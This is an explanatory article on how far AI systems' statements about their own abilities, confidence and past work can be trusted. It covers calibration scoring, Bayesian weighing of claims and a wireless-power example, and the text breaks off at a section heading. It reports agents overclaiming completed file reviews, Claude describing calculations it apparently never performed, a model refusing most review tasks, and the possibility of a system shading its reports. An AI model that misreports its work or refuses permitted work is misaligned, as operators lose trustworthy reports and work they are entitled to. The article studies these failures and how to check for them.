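# Can an AI be trusted about its own capabilities? Self-reports, their limits and how to check them

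## What counts as a reliable claim about one's own abilities

A self-report is any statement an AI system makes about what it can do, how sure it is, what it did, or how it did it. People rely on such statements all the time. A programmer might ask a coding assistant whether it can fix a bug, give it the job because it says yes, and then read its summary instead of the code. Self-reports are often wrong, and researchers now measure how often, look for the causes, and develop ways to check them.

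Suppose an AI system runs a wireless power link, which passes electricity across a gap without a cable, and reports that it can deliver power at ten times the distance its engineers expect. It may have found a setting that nobody had tried, or it may equally have imitated what a very capable controller would say. An engineer would take the same claim seriously from a colleague who had got most of forty such predictions right, or who had test bench readings to show. The system's claim needs backing too, and what counts as backing depends on the kind of claim.

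### How a language model comes to make such a statement

Anyone building such a controller today would probably start from a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in two stages. First, they have the model predict each next word in a vast quantity of text. After each miss, the training procedure slightly adjusts the connections inside the model to make the right word more likely. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text. In the second stage, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and makes similar ones more frequent. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

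Nothing in this outline requires the model to learn what it can and cannot do. People have written many sentences like "I can deliver power at that range," and a model can learn to produce them as it does any other text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a further difficulty: prediction training always requires a guess at the next word, so developers have to teach a model separately when not to answer.

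A controller also has to act. Researchers call a language model an agent when it works in steps, calling tools and using each result to choose the next step. It might run code or open a file, and the power controller would change a frequency and read a meter. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the memory and the standing instructions. It can also record every message, tool call and result in a transcript, which is valuable for checking self-reports because the software, not the model, logs what each tool returned.

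### Four kinds of self-report

The controller's message about distance is a forecast of ability. We can check such a forecast by letting the system try, preferably many times, and counting its successes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this for programming in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had the same models attempt the tasks. They call the stated probability in-advance confidence. A model that reasons at length before it answers could solve the task in its hidden reasoning and only then "predict" success, so the researchers set the reasoning allowance to zero.

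Confidence in an answer comes later, once the model has produced the answer. Suppose the controller has calculated that a receiver is drawing 40 watts and adds that it is 90% sure. Someone can then check the answer with a meter. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes the confidence a model puts into words from the confidence researchers infer from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. In the studies it reviews, the inferred confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does. A stated percentage is therefore more text the model has generated, not a direct reading of its internal state.

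"I measured the received power at twenty positions" is an account of work done, so the transcript is the place to check it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' reports this way in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They had agents review sets of files, then used the tool records to establish whether the agent had received at least one line from each file that appears in no other file. This standard is very lenient, but if an agent reports a complete review and any file fails it, the report is false, however good the rest of the review may be. Smyth and colleagues call such a report an overclaim. The power measurements could be checked the same way only if the scaffold logged the meter readings.

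A model's explanations of its own inner workings are the hardest claims to check. If the controller states that it found its setting by modelling the field around the coils, the transcript can't confirm this, because it records only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers have to examine the computation itself. Anthropic did so for simple sums such as 36 + 59 and found that its Claude model used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. Claude correctly answered 95, but when asked how it got there, it wrongly described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. Such checks are slow and incomplete. Anthropic reports that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort, and that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

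### Why "can it do this?" has no single answer

The question behind a forecast of ability is usually too vague. For example, "Can the controller deliver power at ten times the distance?" doesn't specify how much power is enough, which could be a trickle that only a sensitive meter can detect or a current that charges a car. The answer also depends on the receiver, the coils and how long the controller may spend tuning.

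What a language model can do also depends on its tool budget, the software it runs in and its instructions. In a second programming experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave each model a budget of 70 tool calls per task, enough that it rarely ran out. Whether a model could solve the same task with five calls would be a different question. Smyth and colleagues ran the commercial models inside each developer's own command-line software, which tests the product, because a laboratory scaffold can differ a good deal from what customers use. They ran four openly available models inside one common scaffold, which comes closer to testing the model alone. Agents covered more of the files when the researchers required them to hand parts of the review to helper agents. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused three of the five review tasks outright. For a customer who needs the review, that might as well be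 an inability, but it is little evidence of whether the model could find the faults.

A capability is what a system can achieve under stated conditions, so a forecast that leaves out the conditions is nearly untestable. For example, "I can extend the range tenfold" is compatible with almost any result. A few days of tests could disprove a more specific forecast, such as "With the present coils and an hour of tuning, I can deliver five watts to the standard receiver at ten times the rated distance, in at least eight attempts out of ten."

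### Scoring a system's confidence

Once the conditions are fixed, anyone can score a set of stated probabilities against what happened. The most familiar standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a system gives 75% confidence to many answers, Steyvers and Peters explain, it is well calibrated when 75% of those answers are correct. Overconfidence is the average predicted success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. A system that predicts 90% on average and succeeds 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points. (Barkan and colleagues found every model they tested to be overconfident.)

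Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which a system gives higher confidence to the tasks it will get right. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. Only the ranking counts, so a system could halve all its confidence figures without changing its score.

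The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the probability stated for task i, and oᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A system that states 50% for every task scores 0.25.

An example with ten tasks shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose three controllers each try to power ten receivers at different positions. All three succeed with the same seven receivers and fail with the same three. They differ only in the confidence they state beforehand.

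| Controller | Stated confidence | Average prediction | Actual success | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every task | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% for the seven successes, 20% for the three failures | 69% | 70% | 1.0 | 0.019 |
| C | 100% for the seven successes, 99% for the three failures | 99.7% | 70% | 1.0 | 0.294 |

Controller A is perfectly calibrated, since it reported 70% confidence for each of ten attempts and seven worked. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because its confidence is tied in all 21 pairings of a success with a failure, and AUROC counts each tie as half. A's reports are therefore useless to an operator who wants to know which three receivers to skip. If each success earns a dollar and each failure loses one, an operator who follows A attempts all ten and makes four dollars, while one who follows B skips the three failures and makes seven.

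Controller C, adapted from an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), has the opposite problem to A. Its figures are far too high, but they rank the tasks perfectly. An operator who took them at face value would attempt all ten tasks and do no better than with A, but one who had studied C's record would learn to read 99% as "no". Relabelling can therefore fix bad calibration when discrimination is good, but it cannot fix A's figures, which do not distinguish the tasks A can do from those it cannot.

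A calibration score alone can favour the less useful system. Computer scientists often report the expected calibration error, for which they group predictions by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and success across the groups. A gets a perfect score of zero, while B scores 0.13. It therefore makes sense to report several measures together, as *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) does with the Brier score, the expected calibration error and the AUROC.

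Servajean and Servajean argue that the AUROC mixes knowledge of one's own reliability with skill at the task, because a system that picks up more information about the problem also has more to go on when it judges its own answer. They recommend a measure from psychology called meta-d′, which is the task skill an ideal observer would need to produce the system's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the system's real skill, d′, gives a ratio that equals 1 when the system has used all the information it had. In one of their tests, models had to detect whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's skill was more than twice that of two other models, but the differences in the ratio were too small to be conclusive in practice. The method suits tasks with two possible answers, so it does not carry over directly to a programming job or a power link.

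These scores also don't generalize well. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), both calibration and discrimination vary across tasks, subject areas and models. A controller's good record at ordinary distances is weak evidence about its forecasts at ten times the distance.

### Error and lying

A self-report can be false without being a lie, which in the ordinary sense requires a speaker to say something they don't believe in order to mislead. The power controller's report might be false because its meter is faulty, or because it learned to write about range from overoptimistic product brochures.

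Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a report that the agent's own records contradict. They deliberately leave out intent, so one can identify an overclaim without assuming anything about what the agent wanted. They also distinguish overclaiming from sycophancy and strategic deception, which resemble it. In sycophancy, a model echoes a view that the user has expressed, but their prompts express none. In experiments on strategic deception, researchers give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide. The agents in the file reviews had neither, and nobody told them to conceal anything.

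Some cases are neither honest mistakes nor lies. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it inside the model. Their tools show only part of the model's computation, so the calculation may still have happened. Anthropic calls this behaviour bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of giving an answer without caring whether it is true.

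Intent still affects what an operator can do about a false report. If the controller is merely overconfident, the operator can use its past record to judge how much to discount its next forecast. This assumes the system reports the same way when more is at stake. If it shades its reports to get a particular result, a good record on unimportant questions would protect the operator much less.

### The same failing in people

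People also give false accounts of themselves in good faith. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In a supposed consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position had played a part, nearly everyone said no.

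Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by recalling how they chose. The psychologist Emily Pronin later coined the term "introspection illusion" for people's mistaken belief that they have direct insight into the origins of their own mental states. People do not believe that other people's introspection gives such insight. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 when adding looks similar. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic in some other way.

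The stocking study supports less than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, goes further, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On that view, the shoppers' ignorance of the position effect does not show that they misperceived their own process of deciding.

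Another of Nisbett and Wilson's findings is more useful for judging machines, because we can apply it without deciding what introspection is. They described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them to predict how people would respond. The predictions closely resembled the participants' own reports, including the errors. One could test the power link's controller in the same way. An engineer would get the manuals and a description of the set-up, but no access to the controller, and predict what the link will achieve at each distance. If her predictions keep matching the controller's forecasts, and are wrong in the same places, then the forecasts add nothing to what she could have worked out without them.

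## How to weigh a claim to extend a physical effect far beyond its expected limit

The controller claims ten times the range the engineer expects from the power link. How much she should doubt the claim depends on the basis for her own predictions of what the link will achieve at each distance. Those predictions might come from a law of physics, from a calculation about these particular coils, or only from what people have managed so far.

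### Laws, calculations and records

Suppose the controller reported that the receiver was getting more energy than the transmitter put out. That would break the law of conservation of energy, so the engineer should conclude that a meter is wrong or the report is false until other people get the same result with their own equipment. Physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy made a claim of this kind in September 2011, when they reported that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, had travelled the 730 km from the CERN laboratory faster than light. In the revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) traced the anomaly largely to a badly connected optical cable.

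Engineers calculate most of the limits they quote from the laws of physics plus some assumptions, such as the size of the coils, the frequency and that nothing sits between the coils. If every assumption holds, beating the limit is as unlikely as breaking the laws behind it. But people change coils and frequencies all the time, so the engineer should ask which assumption the system has relaxed and whether it had the means to do so. If the controller can't name one, she should doubt its claim almost as much as a claim to have created energy.

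Past records are much weaker limits, and people easily mistake them for laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on miracles gives the example that dead men stay dead. Everyone has observed this, but it is not a law in the ordinary scientific sense. A claim to beat a record calls for mild doubt and a look at the evidence.

Past failures in wireless power did not rule out later progress. Nikola Tesla tried to send power over long distances more than a century ago but never developed a practical method (Castelvecchi, 2007, *Unwired energy*). Later devices that used magnetic induction worked only at very close range or delivered only milliwatts. Then Karalis, Joannopoulos and Soljačić, in *Efficient wireless non-radiative mid-range energy transfer*, calculated that two coils tuned to the same frequency could pass useful power across a gap several times their own size. They used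 well-known physics, but wrote that it was "far from obvious" how it would perform at such distances.

Kurs, Karalis and colleagues then built the coils and reported the results in *Wireless Power Transfer via Strongly Coupled Magnetic Resonances* (2007). Each coil was a copper helix 30 cm in radius, and together they fully lit a 60-watt bulb from more than 2 metres away. About 40% of the power in the source coil reached the bulb. (Kurs's thesis on the same experiment, *Power transfer through strongly coupled resonances* (2007), gives about 45%.) The efficiency from wall socket to bulb was only 15%, because the circuit that drove the coils drew 400 watts and wasted much of it. The effect was real, and *Non-radiative mid-range wireless power transfer* (2018) presents it as a laboratory experiment for senior physics undergraduates.

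The paper's abstract reports that model and experiment agree to within 5%, but the model relied on a measured value for the coils. The researchers had predicted a quality factor, a measure of how slowly a coil loses energy, of about 2,500. They measured 950, attributed the difference to a layer of copper oxide on the wire, and used the measured value in the rest of their calculations. With the predicted value, the same theory would have put the efficiency at 2 metres near 70%. The researchers understood the mechanism and their claim was correct, but they had still overestimated how well a component would perform before they measured it.

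### A constructed case: from 2 metres to 20

In this invented example, a power link runs at 200 kHz and works across 2 metres with 40% efficiency. Its controller reports that the link can achieve the same efficiency at 20 metres.

For two coils tuned to the same frequency, the best possible efficiency is:

η = U² / (1 + √(1 + U²))², where U = k√(Q₁Q₂)

Here η is the share of the power entering the coils that reaches the load, the device being powered. The coupling, k, measures from 0 to 1 how strongly one coil's magnetic field links the other. Q₁ and Q₂ are the quality factors of the two coils. A coil with a Q of 1,000 loses about 0.6% of its stored energy in each cycle. U therefore compares how fast energy crosses the gap with how fast the coils waste it. At U = 1 the best efficiency is 17%, which Karalis and colleagues considered enough for practical applications.

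If both coils have a Q of 1,000, an efficiency of 40% requires a U of 2.1, and so a k of 0.0021. The coupling falls with the cube of the distance, so ten times the distance gives a thousandth of the coupling. This holds if the gap is much wider than the coils and lies within the near field, the region where a coil's field mostly stays around it instead of travelling away as radio waves. The near field extends to roughly a sixth of a wavelength, which is about 240 metres at 200 kHz. At the 9.9 MHz that Kurs and colleagues used, it would end at about 5 metres, and the calculation beyond that would need different physics.

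| Distance | k | U | Best efficiency | Power needed to deliver 5 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.0021 | 2.1 | 40% | 12.5 W |
| 4 m | 0.00026 | 0.26 | 1.7% | 300 W |
| 10 m | 0.000017 | 0.017 | 0.007% | 70 kW |
| 20 m | 0.0000021 | 0.0021 | 0.0001% | 4.5 MW |

At 20 metres, about one millionth of the power arrives. When U is small, the efficiency is close to U²/4, so it falls with the sixth power of the distance, and doubling the distance divides it by 64. A kilowatt at the transmitter would still give about a milliwatt at the receiver, so only the 40% figure makes the controller's claim remarkable.

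Better coils are one way the claim could be true, but keeping 40% at 20 metres with the same coupling would take a Q of about 1,000,000 in each coil. Karalis and colleagues calculated values between about 1,350 and 4,400 for two designs of copper loop, and the real coil reached 950. A Q of a million would also make the link extremely hard to keep in tune, since a drift of a few hertz would lose almost all the power. The controller can change Q by changing the frequency, but in the formulas of Karalis and colleagues, Q rises only with the square root of the frequency until losses to radio waves take over. Retuning might therefore raise Q by a factor of a few, far less than the factor of a thousand required.

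Larger coils are a more plausible answer. The coupling depends on the distance relative to the size of the coils, so making both coils ten times wider would restore the original k at 20 metres. If the receiver had to stay small, the transmitter would need to be a hundred times wider. For coils like those of Kurs and colleagues, that means a radius of 30 metres. The transmitter would then be wider than the gap, and the cube law would no longer apply.

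Someone could also put relay coils in between. With nine relays, making ten hops of 2 metres at 40% efficiency each, about one part in 10,000 of the power would arrive, which is a hundred times more than over the direct link but still useless. With relays every metre, each hop would pass about 89% and the whole chain about 9%. A beam of microwaves or laser light could do far better, but Karalis and colleagues point out that it needs a clear line of sight, and a tracking system if the receiver moves.

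All of these changes except the retuning need new hardware, so the engineer can ask the controller which change it means and then check for the equipment. If there are nineteen coils in the corridor, the claim is much less surprising. If only the settings have changed, the controller is claiming to exceed the calculated limit while all the calculation's assumptions still hold.

### How far the controller's word should move her

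Bayes' rule tells the engineer how much to change her mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the engineer initially puts the chance that the controller has found a real way to extend the range at 0.1%. Suppose also that such a system answers "I can" 90% of the time when it can do something and 60% of the time when it can't. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so her estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

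The controller's "I can" is weak evidence because it gives the same answer in 60% of the cases where it can't. If it did so in only 1% of them, that answer would raise her belief to about 8%. How often real systems say yes when they can't has to be measured. An "I can't" would be stronger evidence than the "I can" was. The controller says "I can't" in 10% of the cases where it can and 40% of those where it can't, so that answer would cut the odds that it can to a quarter of what they were.

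Now she measures the received power. Suppose the test detects a working link 95% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. A positive result is then 95 times as likely if the link works as if it doesn't, so it raises her probability that the link works from 0.15% to about 12%. A second, independent positive raises it to about 93%. Without the controller's claim, the two measurements would have raised it to 90%.

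Her starting point matters a great deal, and it should reflect the kind of limit at stake. The starting chances below are illustrative.

| Limit the claim would beat | Starting chance | After "I can" | After one positive test | After a second, independent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A past record | 1 in 10 | 14% | 94% | 99.9% |
| A calculation, with no changed assumption named | 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% | 12% | 93% |
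| A law of nature | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00015% | 0.014% | 1.3% |

A million to one is generous for a claim to create energy, and even so, two good tests leave it very probably false.

It also matters who reports the result, because an unreliable reporter weakens the evidence. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, describes a witness who reports the colour of a ball truthfully except when a die comes up six. Seeing the ball would have a likelihood ratio of about 13, but the witness's report has a ratio of about 4. The loss is greater for stronger evidence. If the controller ran the power test and misreported one result in six, the ratio for a positive result would fall from 95 to less than 5, and the engineer's belief would reach 0.7% instead of 12%, so she should take the reading from the scaffold's log rather than from the controller.

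She may also wonder why the controller offered only its word when it had a meter. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes how weak evidence for a hypothesis can make it less probable when strong evidence would have been easy to get if the hypothesis were true. Psychologists had found that people lose confidence in a claim after hearing a weak argument for it, and had called this an error of judgement, but on this analysis the reaction is sometimes sound. The analysis applies here only if the controller was free to run the test.

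### Why a second reading from the same meter may add nothing

The jump from 12% to 93% assumes that the second test could have come out differently. Suppose the false alarms come from a single fault, such as a meter that picks up stray signals from the transmitter and always reads high. If the first positive reading was false, the second reading will also be positive, and if the first was true, the second very probably will be too. A second positive therefore barely helps to distinguish a real effect from a false alarm, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and her belief stays at 12%. Even if the lasting fault caused only half of the false alarms, two positive readings would raise her belief to only about 21%.

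Additional readings that agree can even lower confidence in a result. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A chemical test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, though, the maker added the element that the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests and then falls back towards 50%. A test that is wrong 30% of the time should have given some negatives by then, so a long run of positives suggests that the maker added the element.

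The same thing happened in the OPERA experiment. Critics objected that CERN's long pulses, each lasting about 10 microseconds, made it hard to tell when each neutrino had set out. The team repeated the measurement with 3-nanosecond pulses and, as *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) recounts, released a revised report in November 2011. This dealt with the objection about the pulses, but *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) notes that the repeat relied on the same poorly connected cable as all the other data from 2009 to 2011. The cable carried the time signal to the detector, and Adam and colleagues found that the poor connection had delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds since August 2008. Recording more than 15,000 neutrinos could not correct for the delay, because they were all timed with the same clock.

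*Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, recorded seven neutrinos in the autumn of 2011, all compatible with the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence than another thousand from OPERA would have been. The equivalent check for the power link is a different meter with its own supply, preferably operated by someone who did not install the first.

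### Hume and the many witnesses

In "Of Miracles", a section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume argued that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported event is. A miracle breaks a law of nature, he reasoned, and the uniform experience behind that law is as strong as evidence from experience can be. He concluded that we should ask whether it would be more miraculous for the event to have happened or for the testimony to be false, and "always reject the greater miracle". He added that no miracle had ever had testimony good enough to pass this test.

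Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, is scathing about the essay but shows that the loss of force is sometimes real. If a witness who gets colours wrong 10% of the time reports that someone drew the only white ball from an urn that also held one black ball, the report is 90% likely to be true. If the urn held 999 black balls instead, the report has a 1 in 112 chance of being true, because the witness is now far more likely to have mistaken a black ball for a white one than to have seen the white ball.

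Reports of lottery results are an exception. We believe a newspaper that prints the winning number, even though that number had only a tiny chance of being drawn, because a misprint could have produced any of thousands of other numbers and was unlikely to produce this one. The controller's "I can" resembles the urn, since every way of being wrong leads to the same answer. A forecast of exactly how many watts will arrive at each of twenty positions would be closer to the lottery, since a mistaken controller would be unlikely to give figures that matched the readings.

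The main reply to Hume is to add witnesses. Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses can outweigh any improbability if each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that they need only be more likely to report the event when it happened than when it didn't. The controller would meet this weaker condition, even though it says "I can" in most of the cases where it can't. Each independent witness as reliable as the controller who reports the event multiplies its odds by 1.5, so eighteen of them would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 60%.

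Hume partly accepted the point. He would have believed that the whole world went dark for eight days in 1600 if writers in all languages and travellers from everywhere agreed that it had. But he would not have believed that Queen Elizabeth rose from the dead, even if her doctors, her court and Parliament all said so.

Babbage's reply is weakest where it assumes that the witnesses are independent. Gunn and colleagues applied their analysis to police line-ups, using published error rates for eyewitnesses. They assumed a 50% initial chance that the suspect was guilty and a 1% chance that something about the line-up biased every witness towards him. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could make his guilt 95% certain. Even when the chance of such bias was only 1 in 10,000, ten witnesses who agreed were weaker evidence than three.

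Eighteen copies of one language model would provide far weaker evidence than eighteen strangers at a line-up. The copies share their training, so whatever led one to overrate the power link probably led the others to overrate it too. Asking the same controller eighteen times has the same flaw. Models from different developers would provide better evidence, though they too were trained on much of the same text.

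### Is the controller a witness or an instrument?

Hume wrote about human testimony, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify at all. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, say that, on the standard view, only humans can. They propose the term "quasi-testimony" for what a machine may do under some conditions, while acknowledging that machines and people differ. One difference they list is that a machine's assertions are scripted in advance and tied to a context. This was a fair description of talking devices at the time, but the difference has mostly disappeared because language models can change the subject as easily as their users do.

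The philosopher Billy Wheeler takes the opposite view. As Ganapini (2021) explains in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)*, Wheeler asks whether robots offer testimony or are instruments like calculators and thermostats. He argues that at least some robots can testify because, unlike sundials, they can be designed to deceive. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both accounts for systems that converse and argues for a third category, technology-based belief.

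Bayes' rule works the same way under any of these descriptions, since it needs only the two rates at which the system says "I can". The dispute matters more for how the engineer could learn those rates. She relies on an instrument because she has calibrated it against a standard over the range where she uses it. The controller's meter may have a calibration certificate, but the controller's statements about 20 metres have none. She relies on a human witness partly because the person has a reputation to lose and will have to answer for a false report.

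Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for beliefs. If the controller had been right in 950 of its last 1,000 forecasts under similar conditions, the engineer would have good reason to believe the next one, even if nobody accepted responsibility for it. The argument is more convincing for actions. Someone has to decide whether to remove the cable that now supplies the receiver 20 metres away. If the power then fails, the engineer who approved the change can answer for it, unlike the controller, so she needs to have seen the readings herself.

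## Where a model's statements about itself come from

When the power link's controller writes "I can do that", the claim could have several sources. The model may be repeating the kind of claim people have written about AI systems. Its developer may have put the claim in its instructions or trained it to sound like a confident expert. It may be responding to signs in the conversation that the engineer expects a yes. Or the answer may reflect something inside the model that bears on its chances of success. Only this last source could make the answer more informative than the judgment of an engineer who has read the same manuals, and it is much harder to demonstrate than the others.

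### Other systems' descriptions and the developer's instructions

A language model learns about AI mostly from text that people wrote before the model existed, so that text describes older systems. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, in the early days of chatbots basically every model called itself ChatGPT, because it had little other evidence of what an AI assistant is. The effect has probably weakened as more assistants have appeared in the data. A model can also pick up an identity from another model's outputs if it is trained on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. A model trained on such exchanges might learn to call itself Claude, though this explanation is a conjecture.

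Reputation also affects what a model says about itself. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could recognise their own writing and say which model had produced a text. Only four ever named themselves, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models strongly favoured the GPT and Claude families as answers, and their reasoning often associated good writing with those names.

The system prompt, which is text the developer puts before a conversation and users usually can't see, is much easier to inspect. In the part that Simon Willison (2026) quotes from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, Anthropic tells the model how to answer questions about a suspension connected with export controls: confirm that it happened and refer people to Anthropic's website for anything newer. The answer should be accurate, but Anthropic wrote its substance. If the power controller's system prompt contains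 the line "This unit supports receivers at up to 20 metres", the engineer needs to question whoever wrote it.

A trained persona is harder to define. *The Artificial Self* describes AI identities as incoherent and malleable. A model can identify with a persona or with a whole family of models, and telling it which to adopt can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. Models also readily claim to have made hidden choices they never made. If a user asks a model to think of a number and it replies "Done", it may not have chosen one. Similarly, a model could say "I have found a way to extend the range" because a helpful controller would say that at that point in the conversation, even if it has found none.

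### Which model is this?

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Alexandre Variengien (2026) tested whether models can identify themselves without a system prompt. He asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models "Which AI model do you think you are?" through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. Each model could give several guesses, with a probability for each. The models identified their family correctly, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but did not know their tier (such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or their version (such as Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5). Users of ordinary chat websites seldom notice this, because the system prompt there tells the model its name.

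The models were also bad at judging their general level. Variengien tested this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

He then gave the models free access to the web and let them write code to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out when its training data ended and inferred that it must have been released after that date. This inference is sensible, but anyone outside the model could make it too.

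Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes more from descriptions of older AI systems in its training data than from its own behaviour. Developers train these models on millions of practice episodes with very hard tasks, yet the models seem not to remember solving them. His results, which he calls quick and experimental, fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model trained to be modest. They don't mean that a model's claims of ability are usually too cautious, since Barkan and colleagues found models overconfident about particular programming tasks. A model may underrate its general ability while overrating its chance of completing a specific task.

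The failure to learn from self-testing matters more for the power link. Variengien's result suggests that an engineer should check the meter readings herself, because the controller may not have used them to correct the range it reports.

### What models know and what they claim to know

To work out its version from the end of its training data, a model first needs the date when that data ends. Investors also need this date when they test a model by having it "predict" past prices, since the test is worthless if the model has memorized them. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026. The facts cover the share prices of 50 large companies, the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and monthly statistics such as inflation.

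For example, they asked for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offered 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8% as answers. In a separate prompt they offered each figure twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission that the model didn't know it and was guessing. They removed numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's figure, and measured knowledge only on the remaining 1,340 facts. They also adjusted the scoring of interest rate decisions, because "unchanged" is usually the right answer. Guessing would then score about 27%.

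| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The two small Qwen models claimed to know far more than they did, while GPT-5 claimed to know far less than it did. This comparison is rough because the claims cover all 2,226 facts. GPT-5's claims are still informative, since it was right 34 points more often when it claimed to know a fact than when it didn't. But part of that difference arises because GPT-5 correctly denied knowing any of the 231 scored facts from after its knowledge cutoff, which requires only a rough idea of when its training ended. When Qian and colleagues compared facts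 from the same period, the difference shrank to 18 points.

GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. One example was Intel's closing price in January 2021, $55.51. These denials are less strange than they look, because recognising a figure among four is easier than recalling it, and a person might honestly say "I don't know" and still choose correctly. Even so, they would badly mislead an investor who kept only the questions GPT-5 said it couldn't answer, since it got 75% of those from before its knowledge cutoff right.

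GPT-5's self-reports accurately reflected when its knowledge ended. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches the date OpenAI gives. Llama-3.3-70B's self-reports were much less reliable. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but its claims of knowledge continued until early 2023, nearer to the official cutoff of December 2023. Deducing its version from its recall would therefore start from the wrong date.

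When Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to assume that it was the month before the event, its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The results were similar for GPT-4o and Llama, but DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%. The models may simply have been playing a part as instructed. An engineer can therefore expect a line such as "be cautious about range" to change the controller's statements about its performance at 20 metres without changing the performance itself.

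Qian and colleagues forced each claim into a multiple-choice format. Models might describe their knowledge more accurately in their own words.

### What researchers see inside the model

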